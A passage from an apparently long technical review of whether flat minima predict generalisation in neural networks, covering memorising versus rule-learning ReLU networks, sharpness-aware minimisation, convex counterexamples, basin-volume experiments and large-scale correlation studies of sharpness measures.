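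In the generalising network, 64 examples share four neurons, so at least one neuron fires on 16 or more. The gradients of those examples agree in four entries, which belong to the output weight, the bias and the weights on x₁ and x₂. The squared length of this shared part is 3 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 4, so the curvature in its direction is at least (2/64) · 16 · 4 = 2. A small step in this direction changes the network's outputs on all 16 examples. The gap between the two networks widens with more training data, because the memorising network's top eigenvalue is 12/n for n training examples, while the generalising network's stays at 2 or more.

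The top eigenvalue matters for training because gradient descent on the full training set can stay at a minimum only if that eigenvalue is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 2, it would leave the four-neuron network but could stay at the memorising one. Small batches remove this bias towards the memorising network, but they don't favour the four-neuron network either. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) proves that with one example per step, an exact fit is stable only if its trace is at most 2/η. Both networks have a trace of 12, so both need a learning rate of at most 1/6.

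The sum of squared weights correctly separates the networks by a wide margin. Rescaling cannot explain the gap, because the sums are still about 966 and 14 when we multiply each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the factor that makes the sum smallest and divide its output weight by the same factor. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, which covers weight decay and grokking, therefore uses the same construction.

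Average-case adaptive sharpness also ranks the two networks correctly, mostly because the memorising network needs large biases and the measure perturbs larger parameters more. Worst-case adaptive sharpness ranks them incorrectly, by a narrow margin. These results come from one pair of networks, and other pairs could differ.

### Every test accuracy at the same trace

The two networks are the ends of a series in which each neuron checks the first k coordinates and has a bias of −r(k − 1). Each network in the series has one neuron for each pattern of k signs that occurs in the training set. Exactly one neuron fires, with value r, on each training example, so the training loss is 0 and the trace is 12. Setting k = 8 gives the memorising network, and setting k = 2 gives the four-neuron network if all four sign patterns occur in the training set.

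The networks in between are right on an unseen input whenever its first k coordinates match those of some training example. With 64 training inputs chosen at random, this happens on average for 25% of unseen inputs at k = 7, 58% at k = 6 and 87% at k = 5. So neither training loss nor trace can be used to tell which of these networks does well on unseen inputs.

A memorising network can also give wrong answers to unseen inputs instead of no answer. If we add 192 neurons, one for each unseen input, built in the same way but with the wrong answer as the label, the network gets every unseen input wrong. None of the new neurons fires on a training example, so the training loss and the Hessian entries for the existing weights stay the same, and the entries for the new weights are all zero. The trace is therefore still 12.

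If those 192 neurons have the right labels instead, the network is right on all 256 inputs. The networks with right and wrong labels have the same Hessian, the same adaptive sharpness and the same sum of squared weights, about 43,900. They differ only in the signs of output weights that never affect the training loss, so no measure that depends only on the training loss, the Hessian and the sizes of the weights can distinguish them. This is the eight-input example from Lin, built into a network's weights. A preference for small weights helps only because it favours the four-neuron rule over both of these large lookup tables.

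### What changes without a bias

Without biases, the memorising construction fails because the boundary of the region where a neuron fires is a plane through the origin. If the neuron doesn't fire on x, it fires on −x, unless x lies exactly on the boundary, so it can't isolate one corner of the cube.

In the example with d = 8, a neuron with weights r·xᵢ and no bias fires on every input that agrees with xᵢ in at least five coordinates. That is 93 of the 256 inputs, compared with one when the neuron has its bias. To memorise without biases, a network would have to cancel the unwanted contributions of many neurons on every example, and all the neurons that fire add to the gradient.

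Wen and colleagues turn this into a proof. Once the training set is somewhat larger than the number of coordinates, every possible neuron fires on a substantial share of it. Up to constant factors, the trace of an exact fit then equals

(sum of squared first-layer weights) + d · (sum of squared output weights)

Minimising the trace therefore keeps the weights small, which limits how complicated the network's function can be. Wen and colleagues prove that if n is at least a constant times d·log(d/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ every exact fit with the lowest trace has a population loss of at most about d/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each misclassified example has a squared error of at least 1, so the error rate has the same limit. The theorem doesn't give a usable bound for a particular n, but the rate is good. They note that methods that train only a fixed linear approximation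 of a network need on the order of d² examples for the same task.

A network with four ReLU neurons and no biases can represent the rule exactly, because x₁x₂ = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/2 when x₁ and x₂ are ±1, and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that Wu and Su had already proved a similar result about sharpness and generalisation.

The theorem makes assumptions about the data as well as the network. A bias has the same effect as an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so if the data contained such a coordinate, a network without biases could use it to build the lookup table.

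### Four architectures and what SAM finds in them

Wen and colleagues ask whether training that seeks flat minima fails when bad flat minima exist. They use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst training loss within a set radius of the current weights, rather than the loss at the weights themselves. They run it on one example at a time because earlier theory shows that this version tends to find exact fits with a low trace if the learning rate and radius are small.

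They compare four kinds of two-layer ReLU network, two of which include a simplified normalisation step between the layers. Their BatchNorm divides each neuron's value by its root mean square over the training set, then multiplies by a trainable scale γ. Their LayerNorm divides all the neurons' values on one input by their Euclidean norm.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Does SAM find a network that generalises? |
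|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified BatchNorm | Yes, if the training set meets a strong condition | Yes |
| Simplified LayerNorm | No | Yes |

They had expected SAM to generalise only where every flattest solution does. The first three rows fit that expectation and LayerNorm breaks it.

With BatchNorm, memorising makes a network sharper. If a neuron fires on a share p of the training examples, always with the same value, its root mean square is √p times that value, so its normalised value is γ/√p. A neuron that rarely fires therefore has a large normalised value when it does, which makes the output very sensitive to its output weight. If the first-layer weights are large enough to contribute almost nothing to the gradient, the best choice of γ gives a trace of 4/√p. With 64 examples, the trace is 32 for a network with one neuron per example and 8 for a network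 with four neurons that each fire on a quarter of the examples.

The theorem requires a training set in which each combination of the first two signs appears with the same collection of remaining coordinates, and that collection must vary in every direction. On such a training set, every network with a trace close enough to the minimum gives nearly the right answer on all inputs, and its first-layer weights are almost entirely on x₁ and x₂. SAM also found such a network on a random training set that didn't meet this condition. In each of its four largest neurons, the weights on x₁ and x₂ were between 12.6 and 18.6 in size, while the vector of the other 28 weights had length at most 0.03.

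LayerNorm compares neurons with each other on one input, so it doesn't penalise neurons that fire rarely. If only one neuron fires on an example, its normalised value is exactly 1, whatever its incoming weights are. Each example then adds only 1 to the sum of squared gradients, through the output weight, and the trace is 2. Wen and colleagues prove that this is the lowest trace any exact fit on this task can have, and that both a lookup table and a four-neuron rule reach it.

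### The training runs in detail

All the networks in the experiments had 500 hidden neurons, and the main runs used input dimension d = 30 and n = 100 training examples. There are about 1.07 billion possible inputs in 30 dimensions, so a pure lookup table would be wrong on practically all of them. The baseline was gradient descent with weight decay.

Without a bias, both the baseline and SAM reached perfect test accuracy. With a bias, SAM reached a much lower trace than the baseline but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs. The lowest possible trace here is 4√31, or about 22.3. Wen and colleagues report that SAM's final networks came close to the minimum in every experiment where they could calculate it. SAM therefore generalised badly even though it succeeded in finding a flat solution.

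All the baselines used weight decay and none of the SAM runs did, which weakens the comparison between them. Since the sum of squared weights separates the memorising network from the four-neuron one, weight decay could explain much of the baseline's advantage. The runs are good evidence that low trace isn't enough for generalisation in this architecture, but weaker evidence that SAM gave worse results than plain gradient descent would have.

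With LayerNorm, SAM generalised almost perfectly. Normalisation lets a network look flatter just by increasing its first-layer weights, so Wen and colleagues checked for this. In one run they started the first layer at a hundredth of its usual size, and in others they kept the size of its weights and biases at 10. The networks generalised in both cases. A lookup table and the rule could both reach the minimum trace, so something besides the trace must have led SAM to the rule. The researchers don't identify it.

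SAM also failed to generalise in a network with a bias when they replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it for which they had not proved that flat memorising networks exist. It did worse than the baseline in a three-layer network with a bias. When the inputs were points from a ten-dimensional ball and the correct answer was |x₁| − |x₂|, SAM generalised much better without a bias than with one. The results followed the same pattern for logistic loss with label smoothing, which trains the network towards a fixed level of confidence instead of certainty. The flattest solutions for this loss are the same as for squared error.

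*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) gives the matching result for ordinary logistic loss with one-dimensional inputs. A network can fit any labels and still be arbitrarily flat, because confident networks look flat under this loss.

### Are these networks too contrived to matter?

Several experiments have found that ordinary training also produces flat networks that memorise, at least on some kinds of data, so the problem is not limited to a lookup table designed by hand for an artificial task.

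Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, trained two-layer ReLU networks with plain gradient descent on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a large learning rate of 0.9, the top eigenvalue stayed near 2/η, or about 2.2, as the stability limit predicts. Each neuron ended up firing on at most 10% of the examples while keeping large weights. The mean squared error against the true function was about 1.1, roughly the variance of the noise, so the network had fitted the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, the neurons kept firing on most inputs and the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, but the comparison leaves little doubt that gradient descent can reach the rarely firing neurons on which the lookup table depends.

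Whether low sharpness guarantees generalisation depends heavily on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove that a network with at most one neuron per example can fit any labels on distinct points of a sphere and still have a small top eigenvalue. With no output bias and half the squared error as the loss, the top eigenvalue is at most (D² + 2)/n, where D is the size of the largest label, so it shrinks as the training set grows, like that of the memorising network above. As before, removing the hidden-layer bias restores a guarantee, if the points are spread evenly over the sphere.

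They also trained identical networks on two kinds of 50-dimensional input, adding noise of variance 1 to the labels. On points spread over a sphere, the network quickly fitted the noise, and its error against the true function was 1.02. On points from 20 straight lines, the error was 0.07. Most neurons fired on under 10% of the sphere data, whereas many fired on 10% to 40% of the line data. A plane that cuts a line usually separates off a stretch of it, so a single point on the line is hard to isolate.

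Real data seem to lie between these cases. With 30,000 inputs and the same true function, gradient descent soon fitted random Gaussian inputs exactly, but with MNIST digits it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. The corners of a cube are close to the worst case for flatness because each is an extreme point. So the objection is partly right. The task of Wen and colleagues makes memorising unusually easy, and data with more structure make it harder, though not impossible.

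Memorised examples also appear to add little to the sharpest directions in much larger networks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied a language model with 7 billion weights, and image classifiers they trained with random labels on 10% of the images. They split weight matrices into directions, ordered by an estimate of the curvature averaged over many examples. In one layer of the language model, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

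Their explanation matches the calculation for the top eigenvalue. The loss on each memorised example curves sharply in its own direction, and averaging over many examples makes those directions look flat, while directions that many examples share keep a moderate curvature. Their experiments compare directions within one network, not whole networks, so they don't show that a memorising language model would be flatter overall than one that generalises. But they do make it harder to dismiss the lookup table as a peculiarity of tiny networks.

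## Sharp solutions that do better than flat ones

The lookup table and the four-neuron rule have the same trace, so trace sharpness cannot distinguish them. In other cases, the sharper solution does better on new data. The clearest example does not need a neural network.

### A weight that the training data never touch

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that flatness can fail to predict generalisation even when the loss is convex and smooth, so the failure does not depend on the many separate valleys that a neural network's loss can have. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has only one valley, though its floor may be wide. A loss is smooth if its gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate β, which limits the curvature. Earlier theorems show that ordinary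 gradient descent generalises about as well as possible on such problems when some setting of the weights fits every example.

They also define flatness very strictly. A minimum is ρ-flat if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance ρ of it.

In their example, each input is a list of 2^n zeros and ones, where n is the number of training examples, and a fair coin flip decides each entry. There is one weight per entry, and it affects the loss on an input only if the entry is 1, in which case the weight is active. With n = 10 there are 1,024 weights, and each has a chance of 1/1,024 of being inactive in all ten training examples. The probability that at least one weight is never active is

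1 − (1023/1024)^1024 ≈ 63%

The training loss doesn't depend on such a weight at all. The example also has one extra weight that is always active. The loss on an input is

½ · max(‖active weights‖ − ρ, 0)²

where ‖active weights‖ is the length of the vector of weights that are active for that input. The loss is therefore zero as long as this length is at most ρ.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, the never-active weight is 1, and all the others are 0. The active length is 0 on every training example, and a nudge of length 0.5 can raise it to at most 0.5, so the training loss stays at zero. But a new input activates that weight half the time, and the loss is then ½ · 0.5² = 0.125. The population loss is therefore 0.0625, and it doesn't fall with more training examples, because the number of weights grows with n.

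Suppose instead that the always-active weight is 0.5 and the others are 0. The active length is then 0.5 on every input, so the training and population losses are both zero. But this solution lies on the edge of the flat region. Raising the weight by δ raises the loss by ½δ², the fastest rise that the smoothness condition allows.

Adaptive sharpness also favours the bad solution. It doesn't perturb weights that are zero, and the bad solution's only nonzero weight has no effect on the training loss, so that solution's adaptive sharpness is zero at any radius.

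The example also has good flat minima, such as the solution with all weights zero, which is 0.5-flat and has zero population loss. A rule that accepts any of the flattest minima might return this one or the bad one. The example therefore refutes the claim that all the flattest solutions do well, but not the claim that some do. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether all the flat minima of a problem can be bad.

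The other big limitation is the number of weights. With 50 training examples, the construction needs more than 10^15, far more than any real network has. It shows that flatness can fail to predict generalisation even when the loss is convex and smooth, but not how often this happens with a realistic number of weights. Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the training data do not constrain the weights attached to it.

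### Seeking flat minima can lead to the bad ones

Gradient descent would never move the never-active weight, because its gradient is always zero on the training data. A method that looks for flatness can behave differently. Schliserman and colleagues study sharpness-aware gradient descent (SA-GD), which finds the worst nudge within a radius r, computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. They prove that SA-GD does find flat minima. After T steps with learning rate η, the highest training loss within r of the averaged weights is at most

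D²/(ηT) + 4β · max(r − ρ, 0)²

where D is the distance from the starting weights to a ρ-flat minimum. They also construct problems where the population loss is at least of order η²(r − ρ)²T. If r exceeds ρ by about 1/√T and the learning rate is a constant, the training bound shrinks towards zero while the population loss does not.

In these problems the entries are +1 or −1, and a weight adds to the loss only if it has the same sign as its entry. There is likely to be an entry that is +1 in every training example, so the training data penalise only positive values of its weights. The worst nudge makes one of these weights positive. The gradient step computed there is applied to the actual weight, lowering it from zero to −η(r − ρ). It stays there because no training example penalises a negative value. Each entry has T weights, so every step can push a different one below zero.

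With 10,000 steps, η = 0.25, ρ = 0.05 and r = 0.06, SA-GD leaves 10,000 weights at −0.0025 each, which form a vector of length 0.25. The training loss is zero and stays zero under any change to the weights of length up to 0.05. Half of new inputs have −1 in that entry, and each of these has a loss of ½ · 0.2² = 0.02, so the population loss is 0.01.

SAM replaces the search for the nearby weights with the highest loss with a single step of length r along the gradient, and it may not reach a flat minimum. For example, if the loss is ½ · max(w, 0)² and training starts at w = 0, the gradient is zero and SAM never moves, even though w = −0.5 is a flat minimum with zero loss everywhere within 0.5 of it. In another construction, SAM fits the training data but its population loss is at least of order η²r²T. That proof covers only problems with no guaranteed flat region (ρ = 0).

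These are worst cases. At each step of SA-GD, many nudges raise the training loss equally, and the proof assumes that the method picks a harmful one. The results on high population loss, for both SA-GD and SAM, also need a radius larger than the true flatness radius. Schliserman and colleagues also prove that with n examples, n steps and a radius r not much above ρ, the population loss of both methods is at most of order β/n + βr²n. The bound for gradient descent has only the β/n term, so a radius of about 1/n or less doesn't change the order of the bound.

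### Networks trained on more data

A network that fits all 60,000 training images in MNIST also fits any 60 of them, so it minimises the training loss on those 60 images. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, use this to find sharp solutions without constructing them artificially. They train networks on larger and larger parts of a dataset, then compare all the networks on the loss of the smallest part.

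Their measure of flatness is the volume of the basin around a solution, which they estimate as follows:

1. Choose a random direction by drawing a normally distributed number for each weight and multiplying it by the size of the weights in the same filter or layer.
2. Move away from the trained weights in that direction until the training loss passes 0.1, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat this for 500 directions and average r^N, where N is the number of weights. The volume is this average times a constant.

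The main MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a basin 1% wider in every direction would have about 10^1,016 times the volume. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances.

On the loss of 60 MNIST images, the network trained on only those images had the largest basin, and networks trained on more data had smaller ones. The same was true with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The networks with smaller basins were far more accurate (see table). The table's last two columns give Fan and colleagues' measurements of each network on its own training set, where the longest distance r follows a power law, r ∝ D^α, with D the number of training examples.

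| Data and network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the training data | Test accuracy, all the training data | α | Fall in r implied by 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.184 | 3.6-fold |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | −0.085 | 1.8-fold |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 88.2% | −0.375 | 13-fold |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | −0.339 | 10-fold |
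| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | −0.234 | 5-fold |

Adding training data changes the loss surface. When the loss is computed on 600 images, the network trained on 60 no longer counts as a minimum because its loss is too high, and the network trained on 600 has the largest basin. In the image experiments, the network trained on a given dataset nearly always had the largest basin on that dataset, which fits the argument that training is more likely to find large basins.

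This is good evidence that a much better solution can be much sharper, but not that anyone should look for sharp solutions. The network with 97.7% accuracy is better because it was trained on 59,940 more images, and nobody could find it from the 60 images by preferring small basins. The flattest solution's accuracy of 67.5% is poor compared with what the architecture can learn, but respectable for 60 images.

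### Most sharp solutions are bad

Fan and colleagues also add examples with incorrect labels to a base training set of 6,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The trained network still fits the base set, so it is a minimum of the base loss, but it generalises poorly. Researchers call such a solution a poisoned minimum. Earlier work found that poisoned minima have much smaller basins on the Swiss roll, a classification task with spiral-shaped data, and on photographs of house numbers.

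In the new experiments, wrong labels amounting to about 3% of the base set were enough to shrink the basin noticeably, apart from a few CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning. Wrongly labelled examples also shrank it more than the same number of correctly labelled ones. A network with a small basin may therefore have learned from more good data or memorised bad data, and the basin's volume isn't enough to tell which. Poisoned minima seem to be the more common kind, so a preference for flat solutions can be sensible when the training set is fixed. In one MNIST test with a fixed training set, smaller batches gave larger basins and better accuracy. The link between volume and accuracy therefore changes sign depending on whether researchers vary the batch size or the amount of data.

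### How far to trust the basin volumes

The estimate counts only points reachable in a straight line from the trained weights, so it understates the basin's volume, which is often infinite in ReLU networks. It also uses only 500 directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where sampling one unusually wide direction can make a narrow basin look wide.

The estimate passes the rescaling test in the toy network with weights a and b because rescaling stretches one axis and squeezes the other by the same factor, which keeps straight lines straight and areas unchanged. Neighbouring layers of a real network usually have different numbers of weights, so the stretching and squeezing do not cancel. Multiplying each nudge by the size of nearby weights is meant to correct for this.

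The order of the basins seems fairly robust, since it stayed the same with 50 directions instead of 500 and with a loss threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.1. On 60 MNIST images, the average and shortest distances also made the small-data network look flatter. The exponents are less stable. For the fully connected MNIST network, α changes from −0.184 to −0.265 with the lower threshold, and to −0.086 if the nudges are not scaled to the size of the weights.

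The network's confidence could explain part of the result. A network that has to fit only 60 images may reach very large margins on them, and it then takes a larger nudge to raise the cross-entropy to 0.1. The estimate does not adjust for this.

The pattern is also weaker outside image classification. On the Swiss roll and on arithmetic modulo 97, networks trained on the larger datasets did not have the largest basins on their own training data. But the results varied about as much between random seeds as between the networks being compared, so these differences may be noise.

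Fan and colleagues also observed grokking on modular arithmetic. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and the basin shrank steadily. The network was sharper after it had learned the rule than when it had only memorised the training data. The same comparison on MNIST showed little change. The modular arithmetic result seems to conflict with the finding in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* that training for flatness makes grokking happen earlier, though the two studies measure flatness differently.

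### Tight boundaries

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness mainly reflects the function a network has to learn. They tested this by training small networks to tell which of two concentric circles a point is on, using 100 points. They raised the ratio of the inner radius to the outer from 0 to 0.9 and trained 100 networks at each ratio.

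Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the circles moved closer together. This makes sense because a small change to the weights moves the boundary slightly, and in a narrow gap that is enough to bring it close to some points. The experiment used two sharpness measures that layer rescaling does not change: relative flatness, for which a higher value means a sharper network despite its name, and the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the gradient of the loss.

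With some of the labels randomised instead, training took 20,000 epochs rather than 300, and relative flatness, which is higher for sharper solutions, ended up orders of magnitude higher. Sharpness can therefore come from memorising or from a pattern with a narrow gap. Each ratio gives a different training set and so a different loss surface. The experiment rules out a single threshold for "too sharp" across tasks, but flatter networks could still do better within each task.

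They also trained networks to imitate seven standard mathematical test functions. At the same training loss of 300, sharpness was 20 to 50 for the Rosenbrock and Beale functions and 5 to 10 for three others. This evidence is weaker because the functions' outputs differ in scale. On the inputs used, the Rosenbrock function reaches about 24,800 and the sphere function only 24.5, so larger outputs could account for much of the difference in sharpness.

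### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams and colleagues used ordinary image classifiers in their main experiments. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with no regularisation, with weight decay, or with data augmentation, and repeated each setup with SAM. For each of ten random seeds, all six versions started from the same weights and used the same data order. The table gives averages, with training accuracy calculated as test accuracy plus the reported gap.

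| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

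The sharper a method's solution is, by either sharpness measure, the higher its test accuracy. This holds across all six methods, so Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error is −1.

The same study contains the opposite result. The researchers also trained the unregularised network with other learning rates and batch sizes.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
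| 0.001 | 256 | 72.0% | 34.6 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 76.7% | 27.9 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 83.8% | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 85.0% | 8.8 |

Here tau is +1, and the flattest network is the best. Mason-Williams and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the pooled data. They recommend comparing only networks that share their starting weights, data order and hyperparameters.

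Differences in confidence probably explain much of the first table. Cross-entropy flattens as a network's scores grow, and neither measure corrects for that. The regularised networks were much less overconfident. Their calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.186 without regularisation to 0.014 with augmentation and SAM. Weight decay nearly doubled relative flatness and left accuracy unchanged, as we would expect if it mostly kept the scores small. Harder training images don't explain the augmented networks' relative flatness, because measuring it on unaltered images gave almost the same value (2,973 against 2,903). Dividing the scores by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness, as Andriushchenko and colleagues do, would be a good test of the confidence explanation.

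In a further experiment, researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and every network still reached 100% training accuracy. Relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, rose from 34 to 47, and the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283. But the researchers measured sharpness on the original labels, and a network that has memorised random labels gets most of them wrong. It isn't at a minimum of the loss on the original labels, so its high Fisher–Rao norm mainly reflects its errors. Relative flatness doesn't have this problem because the curvature of cross-entropy in the last layer depends on the network's probabilities and not on the labels. By that measure, the network trained only on random labels (47) is about 100 times flatter than the network with 90.8% test accuracy (4,971).

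Sharper networks do not always generalise better. A SAM radius of 0.25 gave sharp networks with 83.5% test accuracy. A radius of 0.5 gave the highest Fisher–Rao norm, 14.8, but only 62.9% test accuracy, and these networks could not fit the training set. The smallest radius, 0.0025, gave networks that were flatter than the unregularised ones and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%.

Augmentation also made a larger pretrained network, VGG-19, sharper and less accurate on the 200-class TinyImageNet photo collection. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.34 to 20, while test accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.8% and training accuracy stopped at about 79%. Mason-Williams and colleagues think these networks needed more training. Much of their sharpness may come from the remaining training loss.

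## What sharpness has predicted across trained networks

A few sharp networks that generalise well, or flat ones that generalise badly, don't show whether sharpness usually ranks ordinary networks correctly. Testing that requires many trained networks and a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Six comparisons of this kind have shaped the debate. Five are from before 2025 and are now partly outdated, because later studies explained their results differently, criticised their statistics or tested newer kinds of network. The sixth, from June 2026, supports sharpness as a predictor much more strongly than the one before it.

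### Large batches and sharp minima

Large batches let many processors share each training step, but by 2016 practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them often did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, investigated why by training six networks with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They trained each network from five random sets of starting weights until the loss stopped improving.

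Their sharpness measure is based on the highest training loss that a search finds when each weight w can move by up to 0.001 · (|w| + 1). The score is the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss, so a score of 925 means that the loss rose by about 9 if it started near zero.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
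|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech recordings | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave a sharper minimum and a lower test accuracy every time. But the size of the increase in sharpness didn't predict the size of the drop in accuracy. The MNIST network became 167 times sharper and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became 9 times sharper and its accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

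Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so. They trained with small batches for 100 epochs and started a new large-batch run from the weights after each epoch. Runs started from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima with poor accuracy, while later ones ended in flatter minima with good accuracy. This fits their explanation, though early small-batch training could also have helped in some other way.

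Another of their experiments weakens the link between sharpness and accuracy. With data augmentation, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% test accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones, even though the large-batch solution had a sharpness of 271, about 20 times that of the small-batch solution in the table.

According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments traced the accuracy gap to a simpler cause, a shortage of weight updates in large-batch training. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. The experiments closed the gap by adapting the number of updates, the remedy named in the title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). The survey also describes ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a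 learning rate that grows with the batch size. Large batches therefore don't have to generalise worse, and the 2016 result is best read as a correlation among runs where batch size changed both sharpness and accuracy.

### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Jiang and colleagues studied thousands of networks instead of six. They computed more than 40 measures on 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Their main score, the controlled average, is the mean tau among networks that differ in only one hyperparameter.

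Several traditional measures did badly. The number of weights scored −0.154, so larger networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. A bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.434. Sharpness measures did best. The two that combine sharpness with the size of the weights reached only 0.360 and 0.398, but a worst-case measure that scales the change in each weight to that weight's size reached 0.516, which means it ordered about 76% of the pairs of networks correctly.

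The 2016 measure fixed the size of the nudges and recorded the rise in loss. For these measures, Jiang and colleagues instead looked for the largest nudge that kept the training error at or below 10%. A smaller nudge means a sharper network.

As a benchmark, they added random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true gap and scored the result like any other measure. It got 0.487, because networks that differ in one hyperparameter often have almost equal gaps, whose order the noise can reverse. The sharpness measure's 0.516 is impressive by that standard. Over the whole collection, however, the noisy gap had a tau of 0.714 and the sharpness measure only 0.484.

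They also scored the hyperparameters themselves, using the order researchers expected beforehand (for example, that larger learning rates generalise better). The table compares this guess with their best sharpness measure.

| Hyperparameter that varies | Tau of the best sharpness measure | Tau of the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
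| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |

Sharpness predicted generalisation hardly better than the setting itself for learning rate and weight decay, and far worse for dropout. But sharpness is a single number with a positive tau in all seven rows, and using it requires no prior belief about whether raising or lowering a setting helps.

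The test meant to get closer to causes gave a weaker result. Jiang and colleagues calculated how much a measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed 5.4% of that uncertainty, while the true gap with two points of noise added removed 16.4%.

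### Failures that an average hides

Dziugaite and colleagues criticised this method in 2020 because an average can hide failures in individual settings. If a measure orders networks correctly in nine settings and gets every pair wrong in the tenth, its average tau is still 0.8, but anyone working in the tenth setting would do better to reverse its ranking.

In one study, researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds for each combination of learning rate, width, depth, training-set size and dataset. They then compared combinations that differed in only one of these choices, and counted how often each measure wrongly predicted whether the gap between training and test error would grow or shrink. Each of the 24 measures was wrong for every pair of networks in at least one comparison.

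Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many failed in most of the depth comparisons. One measure, based on small random changes to the weights, scaled to their size, did well when the number of layers rose from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its failures occurred on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of comparisons.

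For width, the generalisation gap changed by more than the random variation between runs in only 328 of the 4,000 available comparisons. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out the others, so some of their averages include a lot of noise.

The two studies also disagree about depth on CIFAR-10. The best sharpness measures had a tau above 0.8 in the 2019 study, but no measure did much better than chance on average in the 2020 study. One possible reason is that most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the 2020 ones did.

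A measure judged by its worst comparison fails if even one odd case among hundreds goes against it. This strict standard suits a theory meant to explain generalisation better than it suits a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

### Changing the top eigenvalue without changing accuracy

Kaur and colleagues took a narrower approach in 2022. They changed a few settings of one kind of network, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and recorded the top eigenvalue and the test accuracy. Besides the learning-rate experiment, in which flatter minima stopped helping once the batches were large, they tried four other changes:

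1. They raised the learning rate and the batch size together, keeping their ratio fixed. The top eigenvalue fell, but test accuracy stayed the same.
2. They raised the dropout rate. The top eigenvalue fell, but very high rates made test accuracy worse.
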